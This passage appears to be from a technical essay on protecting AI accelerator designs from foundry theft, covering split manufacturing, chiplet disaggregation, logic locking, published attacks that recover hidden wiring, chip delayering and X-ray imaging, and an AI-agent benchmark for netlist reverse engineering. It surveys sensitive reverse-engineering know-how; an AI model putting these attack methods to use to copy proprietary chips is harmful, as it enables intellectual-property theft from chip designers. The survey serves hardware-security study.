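Even this split needs a second foundry with a lot of capacity. If all of the 8.2 million data-centre GPUs projected for NVIDIA in 2026 had two large dies, and about 60 such dies fit on a wafer, the second foundry would have to finish at least 270,000 wafers a year, or about 23,000 a month. It would receive the wafers after most of the expensive work was done, so each one it ruined would be costly. The longer 2022 version of *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* gives construction costs of $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for fabs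 of the kind needed to finish 45-nanometre chips, which use a process more than fifteen years old.

NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a report by a US defence industry working group, explains why few foundries would want to take part. Each pairing of foundries is in effect a new manufacturing process that someone has to develop and qualify. Its materials must stick together and withstand the same heat, and no design kit or ready-made circuit blocks exist for it yet. The chip industry was then spending an estimated $500 million a year on such blocks for TSMC's processes alone. The foundries would also have to share some of their most closely guarded information. The working group, which included members from Sandia and Novati with direct experience of the problems, saw no near-term prospect of splitting a chip's fabrication with an untrusted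 first foundry.

The next generation of processes will complicate this division with backside power delivery, in which a foundry builds the signal wiring on the front of the wafer, turns the wafer over, thins it and builds the power wiring on the back. *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reported in November that Intel was already shipping chips made this way, while TSMC's version, A16, had not yet brought in revenue. TSMC expected to begin mass production in the fourth quarter, mainly for AI and high-performance computing, according to IBTimes Australia's *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process*. NVIDIA's Feynman chips, due in the second half of 2028, are expected to use A16, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026).

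In TSMC's A16 process, the power contacts reach the transistors directly from the back of the wafer (大原, 2026, *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！ 性能向上の主因はトランジスタではなく裏面電源供給（SPR）にあり？*). If a second foundry made the upper signal wires, it would have to finish them before anyone could start on the back. The wafer would then have to return to the first foundry, or the second would need equipment precise enough to align contacts with individual transistors. Giving the second foundry only the back of the wafer would avoid the extra trip, but it would hide very little from the first, because power wires don't determine what a circuit computes.

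No public report describes a split at 5 nanometres or below. The newest process that the 2022 paper mentions is 28 nanometres. The US government has meanwhile invested in advanced domestic manufacturing, which removes the need for a foreign foundry. Intel has completed RAMP-C, a defence programme launched in 2021 to develop this capacity. Domestic manufacturing protects a design from a foreign government, but the American foundry still gets the complete layout.

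Small orders don't need a second foundry. *LLE* describes a method in which an untrusted foundry makes a chip with a metal mesh in place of some connections, and a trusted laboratory then creates the real connections by editing the mesh with a focused ion beam. The researchers made a test chip to demonstrate this. But an ion beam has to edit chips one at a time, so the method would suit a few special parts much better than millions of accelerators.

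### Dividing the design between dies

The NDIA group was more hopeful about splitting a design into separate dies, which it called functional disaggregation. Each foundry makes a complete die in its own process, and a trusted firm joins the dies. No foundry has to land its vias on another's wires, and a test firm can check each die before assembly. The group warned that the extra connections would reduce performance and give attackers new places to interfere. It didn't expect the approach to work for the most demanding chips.

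AI accelerators have since moved to multiple dies for other reasons, mainly because one die can't be made large enough. Their memory already comes from other companies, so the designer can divide the work at several points.

| Where the work is divided | What the compute-die foundry doesn't see | What the other maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| After M1 | Nearly all wires between gates | Wiring almost as fine as the first foundry's |
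| After M5 | Mostly longer wires | A coarser process that fits the first foundry's rules |
| Between stacked dies | Gates and wires in the other die | A complete chip process and precise bonding |
| At a passive interposer | Wires between dies | A process for fine wiring |
| At an active interposer | Wires between dies and some logic | A mature chip process |
| At the package | A few chosen connections | A packaging plant |

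Stacking two dies can hide more of a design than splitting one die's fabrication between foundries. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) points out that splitting a single die lets the designer withhold only its upper metal layers. With two stacked dies, the designer can also place some of the gates in the second die. Alternatively, the second die can contain only wires, which gives much the same result as split fabrication without requiring the second foundry to build on unfinished wafers.

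The number of contacts between the dies limits how finely a designer can divide the circuit. Contacts spaced 10 micrometres apart number 10,000 per square millimetre, or about eight million on an 800-square-millimetre die. Each of Rubin's compute dies has about 168 billion transistors, or 42 billion gates at four transistors per gate. Even if none of the contacts carry power, there is only one for about every 5,000 gates. The designer could move whole modules to another die, but could not send every gate's output through that die.

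An interposer, the slab of wiring on which the dies sit, doesn't need advanced transistors, so it is easier to make elsewhere. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes how a designer can route the connections between chiplets through the interposer to hide them from the foundries that make the chiplets. An active interposer also contains transistors, so it can hold part of the logic. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) suggests putting the routers of the chip's internal network in an active interposer that a trusted domestic plant makes on a mature process. All messages between chiplets would then pass through circuits that the chiplets' makers don't control.

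Having another company make Rubin's interposer would hide little of the design from TSMC. Rubin has only two compute dies, and the interposer's wires mostly connect memory stacks to the circuits that drive them, which TSMC can see in the compute dies' layout. TSMC also sees all 224 cores, including their matrix units, schedulers and on-chip memory, and the wiring that joins them within each die. The interposer maker learns where the dies connect but not what they compute, and the memory suppliers learn little more than the interface to the processor. In a chip built from dozens of small chiplets, the wiring between them might reveal a lot more about the design.

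To change this, the designer would have to move important logic out of the compute dies. Matrix units are poor candidates because they exchange huge amounts of data with nearby memory every clock cycle. Control circuits such as network routers and memory controllers are more suitable, as they are for redaction, but they would run more slowly on a mature process, and sending signals to another die takes time and energy. A foundry with everything except the routers could probably design its own routers, much as it could replace a redacted scheduler.

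Splitting a chip into more dies doesn't limit a company's access to the design if that company makes all of them. NVIDIA's Feynman is expected to stack chiplets using TSMC's SoIC technology. TSMC plans to raise its SoIC capacity to 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, compared with an earlier target of 20,000 by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网. Stacking dies would make it easier for NVIDIA to divide the design between foundries, but these plans would bring even more of the work to TSMC.

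### A key in the package

The cheapest division in the table, termed "poor man's split manufacturing" in the 2022 paper, combines splitting with logic locking. The designer adds ordinary key gates and connects each key input to a contact on the surface of the die. The foundry makes the whole die but never learns the key. A trusted packager then wires each contact permanently to a 0 or a 1. A 128-bit key needs 128 contacts and no secure memory. A packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million.

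The paper proves that the foundry's layout contains no information about this wiring, but the proof assumes that the foundry can't get a finished chip, and the paper excludes attackers who probe one. A foundry that buys an accelerator can open the package and trace the fixed connections, or use the chip as an oracle for the SAT attack. One purchase would be enough, because all the chips share the key. For NVIDIA's chips, this approach would also mean moving the packaging away from TSMC.

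### Germany's distributed-manufacturing project

Germany tried a broader version of this approach in Tech-for-Trust (T4T), a federally funded network that ran from April 2022 to March 2025. Fraunhofer IZM's Dresden centre coordinated it with Bosch, and the other partners included Audi, the chipmaker X-FAB and several research institutes. According to Fraunhofer IZM, suppliers inside and outside Europe would make the components, and a trusted assembler in Germany would put them together.

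The project worked on two main demonstrators. The first places chiplets of different sizes on a silicon interposer, using at least two bonding methods. Its contacts are five micrometres wide and ten micrometres apart, the spacing used in the calculation above. The second demonstrator joins two wafers from different factories into a stack with encrypted memory.

Fraunhofer IZM overstates the protection when it says that suppliers' inability to draw conclusions about the whole system from their own parts "makes copying impossible". A supplier can still copy the part it makes, so the claim depends on no single part being worth much by itself. This may be true of a car's control system assembled from many modest chips, but an accelerator's compute die contains most of the valuable design.

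The project also found that the field lacked standards, design rules and assembly design kits (the packaging equivalent of a foundry's PDK) for highly integrated chiplet systems. Chiplets with edges longer than 20 millimetres were especially difficult, because even a slight tilt during bonding can ruin many of them. Rubin's compute dies are in this size range.

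## Recovering the hidden wiring of a split chip

Split fabrication hides a chip's upper wiring from the foundry that makes its transistors, but the foundry can often guess some of it. Designers normally lay out the whole chip with ordinary software before splitting the design. The software optimizes the layout for size, speed and power use, which leaves clues about the upper wiring in the lower layers.

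### Narrowing down the possible wires

Suppose the cut leaves 20 gate inputs with nothing driving them and 20 gate outputs that lead nowhere. If each output belongs to exactly one input, the number of ways to match them is

20! ≈ 2.4 × 10^18

A computer checking a billion matchings per second would need about 77 years to go through them all. If clues leave only three plausible partners for each input, there are at most

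3^20 ≈ 3.5 × 10^9

matchings, which take 3.5 seconds.

*Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) introduced the proximity attack, which infers the missing connections mainly from distance. Placement software puts connected gates near each other because short wires are faster and take up less space. The researchers assumed that the designer had divided the circuit into blocks, with the wires inside each block in the lower layers and the wires between blocks in the upper ones. The attacker picks an unconnected input, lists the unconnected outputs of other blocks, and rules out any that would create a loop of gates with no register in it. The attacker then connects the input to the nearest remaining output and moves on to the next input.

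The attack found 96% of the missing connections on average in benchmark circuits with up to 3,513 gates. That rate can still leave most circuits with at least one wrong connection. If a circuit has 100 hidden wires and each guess has an independent 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.96^100, or less than 2%. The attacker also can't easily tell which guesses are wrong.

Designers now often flatten their circuits, laying out all the gates together rather than in separate blocks. According to Perez and Pagliarini's survey, Wang and colleagues developed an attack on such circuits that uses three more clues. Routing software tends to run a wire towards its destination, so the stub left below the cut often points towards it too. A gate can drive only a limited electrical load, so one output can feed only a limited number of inputs. A connection that would make a signal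 too slow for the chip's clock is unlikely to be real.

This network-flow attack also chooses all the connections together. It treats each possible connection as a pipe from an output to an input, with a penalty based on distance. The load limit caps how much each output can supply. A standard algorithm then finds the way to supply every input with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose outputs A and B are at positions 0 and 3 on a line, inputs p and q are at positions 2 and 5, and each output can drive one input. If the proximity attack starts with p, it connects p to B, which is one unit away. That leaves a five-unit wire from A to q, for a total length of six. The network-flow attack connects A to p and B to q, for a total length of four. This wiring is closer to what layout software would produce.

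The network-flow attack recovered 93% of the hidden connections in a flattened circuit with 3,513 gates, and the proximity attack recovered 42%. In a flattened circuit with 94,249 gates, the network-flow attack recovered 17% and the proximity attack less than 1%.

### Larger circuits and neural networks

Magaña and colleagues tried several proximity attacks on a circuit with 847,000 gates, split after metal layer M2. According to Perez and Pagliarini, the best attack recovered only 5.5% of the hidden connections. A related method adjusted its search area to how crowded the wiring was. The right partner appeared in 82% of its candidate lists, but its best guess was right only 0.65% of the time.

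A candidate list is most useful when it is short. Zhang and colleagues used machine learning on the same circuit, and with a cut after M4 their lists contained the right partner 75% of the time. Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020) report in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* that these lists typically had hundreds or even thousands of entries. Even with short lists, a large circuit is hard to search, because 1,000 hidden wires with three candidates each give about 10^477 combinations.

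Li and colleagues trained a neural network to pick one partner from up to 31 candidates. The network receives measurements such as distance, load and the length of wire in each layer, along with images of the wiring around the cut ends at three scales. The training data came from nine circuits that were not used in the tests. On the circuits that the network-flow attack could finish within about 28 hours, the neural network recovered an average of 11% of connections after a cut at M1 and 66% after a cut at M3, compared with 9% and 59% for the network-flow attack. The neural network took about ten seconds per circuit, while the network-flow attack averaged almost four hours for the M1 cuts.

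On the 94,000-gate circuit, the neural network recovered 4.6% of connections after a cut at M1 and 23.7% after a cut at M3. The M3 version had 9,359 possible sources, so a random guess would be right about 0.01% of the time. The network did about 2,000 times better than that, but it still got about three-quarters of the connections wrong.

### Why the percentages disagree

Several groups attacked the same two benchmark circuits, called c7552 and b18, with very different results.

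| Attack | Cut after | c7552 (3,513 gates) | b18 (94,249 gates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity, circuit in blocks | not stated | 94% | not tested |
| Proximity, flattened circuit | not stated | 42% | under 1% |
| Network flow, original test | not stated | 93% | 17% |
| Network flow, rerun by Li and colleagues | M1 | 12% | timed out |
| Network flow, rerun by Li and colleagues | M3 | 50% | timed out |
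| Neural network | M1 | 11% | 5% |
| Neural network | M3 | 72% | 24% |

The same attack on the benchmark circuit c7552 recovered 93%, 50% or 12% of the connections, depending on the test. Much of the difference between the last two figures comes from the layer at which the chip was split. A split at a higher layer leaves fewer wires to guess and gives the attacker more finished wiring to learn from, so a recovery percentage is of little use for judging a chip's security unless the split layer is also reported.

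A circuit's gate count can also overstate how hard the attack was. When Magaña and colleagues cut their 847,000-gate circuit after M8, it had only 1.2% as many loose ends as after a cut at M2, so the attacker effectively faced a much smaller circuit. Their attacker also had the complete netlist from another source. As Perez and Pagliarini point out, someone who already has the netlist can lay out the chip again and has little reason to recover the original wires. Many of the benchmark circuits, including c7552, come from research on chip testing and are far smaller than today's designs.

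### What this means for an accelerator

An accelerator has far more gates than any of these benchmarks. Each of Rubin's compute dies has about 42 billion. If a cut hid 1% of the gates' output wires and an attack recovered half of those, about 210 million wires would still be missing or wrong, and the netlist would not produce a working copy.

The attacks don't necessarily fail on large chips, however, because accuracy doesn't fall steadily with size. Li and colleagues recovered a slightly larger share of connections in b18 than in a circuit with less than half as many loose inputs, at both cuts. This makes sense because most of the clues are local, and a gate in the middle of a huge chip has much the same neighbourhood as a gate in a smaller one.

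Repetition also makes the task smaller. Designers usually lay out a core once and then copy the layout, so an attacker who recovers the wiring of one of Rubin's 224 cores has recovered it for all of them. Each core has at most 375 million gates (all of Rubin's gates divided by 224), which is still more than 400 times as many as the 847,000-gate benchmark. But each core contains several matrix units, each with many similar multipliers. An engineer who recognizes an almost correct multiplier can probably fix the remaining wires. Perez and Pagliarini raise this possibility but say that researchers haven't agreed on whether attackers can use a partly recovered netlist.

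A major foundry would also have better training data than the researchers did. The machine-learning attack needs complete layouts to learn from, which the survey counts as a limitation because someone with only the lower layers may not have them. TSMC has complete layouts of the chips it makes in full, including previous generations of the same customer's products. These published attacks date from 2013 to 2019, and Li and colleagues trained theirs on a machine with a single graphics card. A foundry using current methods could probably do considerably better.

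However, the realistic cut for an accelerator is above M5 and hides mainly long wires, for which distance is a weaker clue. When Zhang and colleagues cut the 847,000-gate circuit after M6, their best single guesses were right about 2% of the time, although up to 83% of the candidate lists contained the right answer. The foundry would then know how most small pieces of the chip work, but not how all of them fit together. That may be enough for a competitor who wants to learn how a matrix unit works, because most of the unit's wiring would be in the lower layers.

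There is less evidence on how well an attacker could guess the wires between chiplets, since these attacks all targeted wires within one die. *2.5D Root of Trust*, from June 2026, still calls split manufacturing "highly effective" and argues that chiplet foundries can't infer the complete system without seeing the interposer's wiring. That seems too confident, because designers also try to keep interposer wires short, so the positions of a chiplet's contacts probably reveal some of its connections.

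### Attacks that use a finished chip

Two attacks in Perez and Pagliarini's survey recovered a logically correct circuit every time, including for the benchmark circuit b18. Both are versions of the SAT attack, which uses a working chip to rule out wrong keys. A split chip has no key, so the attacker adds a multiplexer at each unconnected input that can select any of the possible sources, and treats its settings as key bits. With 20 possible sources, each multiplexer needs five key bits, so 20 unconnected inputs need 100.

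Chen and colleagues added conditions to rule out settings that connect gates in loops, and used a solver method derived from CycSAT, the attack on loop-based locks. Their second version used distance to remove unlikely connections, which made the multiplexer network smaller and the attack faster.

For seven of the benchmarks, the first version found exactly the original wires. For the others, it found different wires that gave the same outputs. That circuit may run at a different speed from the original, but this is a small obstacle for a copier who already planned to redo the layout for another foundry.

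These results require a packaged chip to use as an oracle, so they don't contradict the low percentages above, where the attackers had only the lower layers.

### Moving gates and lifting wires

Designers can try to remove the clues or make them misleading. The table gives results from Perez and Pagliarini's survey.

| Defence | Gates | Recovered without defence | Recovered with defence | Reported cost |
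|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the pins of blocks | 3,513 | 94% | 91% | not reported |
| Separating connected gates | 3,513 | 13% | 2% | under 10% in area, power and delay |
| Lifting selected wires | 3,513 | 98% | 0% | 17% more area, 9% more power |
| Laying out a false netlist | 3,513 | 94% | 0% | under 10% overall |
| Moving selected gates | 94,249 | 15% | 14% to 17% | 1% to 8% more wire |
| Lifting and extending wires | 94,249 | 12% | 3% | 5% more wire |

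Rajendran and colleagues' own defence was to swap pins so that a pin's nearest partner would often be the wrong one. They swapped 49 pairs in the circuit c7552, but the attack still found most of the connections. Moving selected gates did little to protect b18, and two of the three variants slightly helped the attacker.

Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, measured how much the distance between gates reveals about their connections. For a random pair of gates, let X be 1 if they are connected and 0 if not, and let D be the distance between them. The information that distance gives away is

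I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

where H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about the connection in bits, and H(X | D) is the uncertainty that remains once the distance is known. Suppose a quarter of all pairs are close together, half of those are connected, and no distant pairs are. One pair in eight is then connected, so H(X) is 0.54 bits. Knowing the distance settles the matter for distant pairs and leaves a full bit of uncertainty for close ones, so H(X | D) is 0.25 bits. Distance gives away the other 0.29 bits. If connected pairs were equally common at both distances, it would give away nothing.

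As the researchers shuffled more of c7552's gates, this measure and the attack's success fell together, roughly in a straight line. But shuffling all the gates can add as much as 600% overhead to a layout. Their lower-overhead methods group gates that have few or no connections to one another and give each group its own region, so connected gates usually end up in different regions. This reduced the network-flow attack's success by a factor of 5.3 after a cut at M1 and 3.2 at M2, but only 1.7 at M3, the easiest of the three cuts to manufacture.

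Wire lifting moves connections from the lower layers to layers above the cut. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* describes a method with three parts. It lifts wires that feed many gates, because one wrong guess about such a wire spreads errors widely. It places special cells that let the designer choose how far apart a wire's loose ends are. It also disguises short wires by adding a dummy source that looks as plausible as the real one.

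In the false-netlist method, the designer swaps some connections before running the layout software, which then places the wrong pairs of gates close together. The upper wiring restores the right connections, so an attacker who infers connections from the distance between gates will tend to reconstruct the false circuit.

In a comparison in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, an attacker recovered 0% of the hidden connections on seven small benchmarks protected by wire lifting, but the attacker's netlists still had an average structural similarity of 30% to the originals. These tests show only that existing attacks failed. Li and colleagues left attacks on protected layouts to later work, and a foundry that knew the defence could train a model on layouts with the same protection.

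*Concerted Wire Lifting* (Patnaik, Ashraf et al., 2021) says the trade-off between cost and security is limiting the adoption of split manufacturing. Lifting many wires to the upper layers would be especially awkward for an accelerator because those layers have fewer, wider tracks and also carry power. Moving too many short wires up may leave no room for the long ones.

### Gates that look alike

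*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) proposed a more formal measure called k-security. It assumes that the attacker already has the whole netlist and wants to tamper with a particular gate. The attacker must work out which physical gate in the lower layers corresponds to that gate in the netlist. A design is k-secure if every gate is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others.

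The three-bit counter from earlier sections has three registers, two XOR gates, one AND gate and one inverter. If all its wires are hidden, an attacker can't tell the three registers apart, or the two XOR gates. But there is only one inverter, so its position is obvious, and the counter as a whole is only 1-secure. Hiding wires can't fix this, so the designer has to add dummy inverters or build the inverter from a more common type of gate.

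The measure is useful for judging protection against sabotage, because an attacker who changes one of k identical-looking gates has only a 1 in k chance of hitting the right one. It is much less useful for judging protection against theft, because it assumes that the attacker already has the design. Raising k also adds large overheads. For one small benchmark, going from a k of 1 to 48 meant lifting every wire and added 477% to the total wire length. Sengupta and colleagues put the added delay at about 200%. A later method that adds dummy gates reached a k of 25 on a small benchmark with about 60% more area and 300% more wire.

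### Putting a key in the upper wiring

A designer can also combine split fabrication with logic locking. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) describes a method that adds key gates to the lower layers and sets the key with wires above the cut. Each key gate connects to one of many tiny cells that output a constant 0 or 1. The designer scatters these cells at random and runs the whole connection through the upper layers.

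The attacker then can't use the usual clues to infer the key, because the position of a constant cell is random, no stub points towards its key gate, and a signal that never changes has no timing limit. If each of k key bits is a coin flip, the chance of guessing all of them is (1/2)^k, or about 3 × 10^−39 for the 128 bits used in the paper.

In tests against this locking method, the network-flow attack recovered 15% of the ordinary hidden connections after a cut at M4 and 32% after a cut at M6, but only 51% and 54% of the key bits, close to random guessing. The locked layouts were about 10% smaller than the originals because the method removed some logic, but they used 15% to 20% more power and were 6% to 7% slower. A simpler lock in the 2022 version, with 80 key bits, increased area by about 4% and power by 5% to 6%, with almost no effect on speed.

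Because this approach doesn't depend on hiding many wires for its security, it suits an accelerator better than ordinary split fabrication does. The designer can cut the layout at a high layer, where the second foundry needs less precise equipment, and still hide the whole key.

The proof covers clues about how the key wires connect, but the lock can also reveal the key. The 2022 version uses ordinary randomly placed key gates, which are vulnerable to attacks such as SCOPE and OMLA even if the attacker doesn't have the missing wires. The designer would also have to choose a lock that resists these attacks.

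### When the foundry can buy the chip

The defences above and Imeson and colleagues' guarantee both depend on split fabrication's usual assumption that the first foundry can't get a finished chip. A foundry that could buy one could take it apart and read the missing wiring.

An accelerator on open sale meets this condition only until the first units reach customers, because the foundry could then obtain a working chip. The foundry already has the lower layers, so it needs only the wires above the cut, which are wider and easier to image than those below. It could also query the chip and run the SAT attack. Lifting wires or setting the key above the cut would not prevent this, because every working chip contains the real connections.

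An advanced foundry could then draw the missing layers, make masks for them and finish surplus wafers without the second foundry. For chips on open sale, split fabrication therefore delays copying and overproduction until some time after launch. Each new generation would bring another delay, which might matter to a designer who replaces its products every year or two, but the first foundry could repeat the attack on each generation.

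Patnaik (2018) tried to stop both foundries and buyers from recovering a chip's design by splitting it between two stacked dies and disguising the connections between them. Protection after sale depends on how well the disguise hides those connections from someone who takes the stack apart. Ordinary split fabrication offers no protection against this.

A company that keeps all its accelerators in its own data centres could keep the upper wiring secret for as long as the chips exist. The first foundry would then have to rely on clues in the lower layers, so wire lifting and a key in the upper wiring would be worth considering. The company would have to keep track of defective chips as well as working ones, because a chip too faulty to serve as an oracle may still have all its upper wiring intact. The second foundry and the packaging and test firms would have to be equally careful, and none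 of these precautions would help if the netlist leaked from the designer.

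## Reading a design from a finished chip

Most buyers, unlike a foundry that made part of the chip, start with no design files, so they have to take the chip apart, image the inside and work backwards to a netlist.

### From package to netlist

An accelerator's compute dies usually sit with their wiring facing the interposer and a heat spreader on their backs. The attacker has to remove the heat spreader, separate the dies from the interposer without cracking them, and clean off the leftover solder and glue.

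The next step is to image the wiring. According to Levi and Aeppli's *The Naked Chip* (2022), a modern processor has more than 15 layers of wiring, with the finest wires at the bottom. Scanning electron microscopes can resolve a few nanometres but image only the surface, because electrons don't travel far enough into the material, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The attacker therefore images the top layer, polishes or etches it away, and repeats this down to the transistors. The lowest layers are only tens of nanometres thick, while a large die is almost three centimetres across, so slightly uneven polishing will expose a different layer in one corner of the die than in the rest.

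An image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, at 5 nanometres per pixel, covers a square 50 micrometres wide, so a die of 814 square millimetres needs about 330,000 images per layer. Software stitches these together at their overlapping edges and aligns each layer with the one below. The lowest wires and the gaps between them are less than 20 nanometres wide, so an alignment error of four pixels (20 nanometres) can make a via appear midway between two wires, with no way to tell which one it connects to.

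Software then marks which pixels are metal and follows each wire through the vias to the gates it connects. Foundries also add metal that isn't part of the circuit, to keep each layer even for polishing. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, compared images of part of a chip with its design file and found a regular grid of these filler squares that the file didn't contain. Their software also merged some neighbouring vias, an error that could create a false connection in a netlist.

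The last step is to identify the gates. Designers build circuits from a library of standard cells, which are ready-drawn gates that look the same wherever they appear. The attacker works out what each type of cell does from its transistors, and software then finds all the copies. The attacker therefore has to work out perhaps a few thousand drawings instead of all 42 billion gates in one of Rubin's dies.

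### How long the imaging takes

NVIDIA's H100, an older accelerator, has a die of 814 square millimetres. If each pixel covers 5 by 5 nanometres, one layer requires

814 × 10^12 nm² ÷ 25 nm² ≈ 3.3 × 10^13 pixels

A microscope that captures 10^8 pixels a second would take nearly four days to image each layer, or about eight weeks for 15 layers. At one byte per pixel, the images would fill about 490 terabytes. Neither the time nor the storage would deter a government or a large company, which could also buy several chips and microscopes and divide the layers among them.

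This estimate leaves out the time for polishing, moving the sample, overlapping the images and repeating bad ones. It also assumes 5-nanometre pixels are fine enough, although only about four fit across the narrowest wires. Pixels half as wide would quadruple the time to more than seven months. The upper wires are much wider, though, and with 50-nanometre pixels a layer would take about an hour.

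Modern transistors are also three-dimensional. In the newest type, the gate surrounds thin channels of silicon, so a view from above doesn't show the whole structure. PARADIM (2026), a US materials research facility, reported three-dimensional images of such a transistor, taken from a thin slice of a test structure, that show atomic-scale roughness along the channel. That much detail would help someone copy the manufacturing process, but a netlist requires only the type of each transistor and its connections.

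Errors are a bigger problem. Even if software misread only one gate in a million, a Rubin die would have 42,000 wrong gates, and a single wrong gate can stop a chip from working.

Repetition helps with both time and errors. If Rubin's 224 cores are split evenly between its two dies, each core takes up at most 1/112 of a die. On an 814-square-millimetre die, that is 7.3 square millimetres, which the microscope in the estimate could image in 12 hours for all 15 layers. The attacker could also image three copies of the core and take a majority vote. Suppose the chance of misreading any one gate is 1 in 10,000. A core with 375 million gates would then have 37,500 errors in a single copy. The chance that at least two of three copies are wrong in the same place is about

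3 × (10^−4)² = 3 × 10^−8

which leaves about 11 errors in the whole core. This assumes that errors are independent. If the software always misreads a certain shape of via, all three copies will contain the same mistake. The attacker must also image everything outside the cores, where there may be only one copy of each circuit.

IARPA, which had earlier funded split fabrication, also funded faster imaging tools through a programme called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics). RAVEN aimed to image every layer of one square centimetre of a chip within 25 days. At that pace, an 814-square-millimetre die would take about 200 days, three and a half times the estimate above. The difference roughly indicates how much time the practical work might add.

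### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can show its layers without stripping them off. No X-ray lens can focus finely enough to do this, so ptychography works without one. Researchers move the sample through the beam in small, overlapping steps and record how the X-rays scatter at each step. An algorithm then finds the structure that best fits all the recorded patterns. Repeating this from different angles gives a three-dimensional image.

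In 2017, the Paul Scherrer Institute's group in Switzerland used the method on a pillar 10 micrometres wide, cut from an Intel processor that cost about $50. Levi and Aeppli describe the group's next instrument, which tilts a flat chip in the beam so nobody has to cut out a sample. In 2024, the group reached a record resolution of 4 nanometres after finding and correcting a slight wobble in the beam. The sample was a pillar less than 5 micrometres wide, and collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The researchers imaged AMD Ryzen processors made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new x-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*.

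These experiments need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. NIST, the US standards institute, has built a laboratory alternative from an electron microscope, whose beam produces X-rays when it hits a layer of platinum on the chip. Levine and colleagues used it for the comparison with the design file. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues then gave it a much larger detector, as described in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip in just over 10 hours. The same region had previously taken about 240 hours.

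| Year | Chip process | X-ray source | Region imaged | Resolution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 nm | Synchrotron | 300 µm square | 500 nm | 30 hours |
| 2019 | 16 nm | Synchrotron | 40 µm wide | 19 nm | 60 hours |
| 2023 | 130 nm | Laboratory | 100 µm² | enough for 160 nm wires | 20 days |
| 2024 | 7 nm | Synchrotron | Pillar under 5 µm wide | 4 nm | 40 hours |
| 2026 | 130 nm | Laboratory | about 25 × 10 µm | 75–80 nm | 10 hours |

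All of these regions are tiny compared with an accelerator. A pillar 5 micrometres wide covers about 20 square micrometres of a chip, so an 814-square-millimetre die would yield about 41 million pillars. At 40 hours each, imaging them all on one instrument would take almost 190,000 years. An upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, but the whole die would still take more than 4,600 years.

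Levi and Aeppli expect better X-ray sources and optics to increase the number of X-rays reaching the sample by a factor of up to 10,000 one day. However, Levine and colleagues point out that the number of X-rays needed for a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Going from 19 nanometres to 2 therefore takes

(19 ÷ 2)^4 ≈ 8,100 times as many

That would use nearly all of the improvement on the same 40-micrometre patch. The brighter beam could instead image an entire 814-square-millimetre die in about five months, but at a resolution of 19 nanometres, which is too coarse for the lowest wires.

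The laboratory instrument would need to improve even more. Wires 20 nanometres wide are an eighth as wide as those in the NIST sample, so imaging them would take about 4,100 times as many X-rays. The source would also have to be smaller, which would reduce its output by a factor of at least 64. Fonseca and colleagues think they could have collected enough data in under two hours, but the two factors together would turn two hours into about 60 years.

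In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi said that after a few upgrades there would be "no real barrier" to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. He also worked on *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. The group hopes to speed them up by exploiting the flat, layered structure of chips. Later work has also covered small regions. For example, *BeST* (2026) describes a new reconstruction method that its developers tried on part of a 40-nanometre microcontroller. For now, someone who wants the design of a whole accelerator would do better to strip the chip and image it with electron microscopes, perhaps using X-rays to check a few difficult spots.

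### Making sense of the netlist

A netlist recovered from a chip has no names or modules. Older programs can find and label registers, adders and state machines in it, but they don't produce complete RTL. Researchers tested many of these programs on circuits with 100,000 gates or fewer. Over the past year, several groups have tried AI agents instead.

*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on small circuits that the researchers had designed themselves, using tasks that couldn't be solved by copying the netlist. In one, the agent had to write tests that exposed eight planted faults in a circuit of 2,072 cells. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed in three of five runs when it started from the netlist and in two of four when it started from the layout. Starting from the layout increased the median time from 25 to 37 minutes. Given the layout, the agent wrote its own program to trace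 the wires and then carried on as it would have with a netlist. In another task, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek repaired all eight faults in 24 of 34 runs.

The same researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the layout of a small accelerator for softmax, a calculation that AI models use to turn scores into probabilities. The accelerator has about 1,900 gates. In under ten minutes, the model produced RTL that matched the original's outputs in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. It also found and fixed an error in its own extraction.

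These agents had an easier job than someone working from a real chip would. They had perfect layout files, and in these tasks they could look up what each standard cell does. In the fault-finding task they also had a full specification. After Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions, the share of steps GPT-6.1-sol spent analysing the netlist fell from 33% to 2%, but it passed about as often. It wrote a model from the specification and looked for differences in behaviour. An accelerator's public documentation describes its instructions and data formats but is much less complete than that specification.

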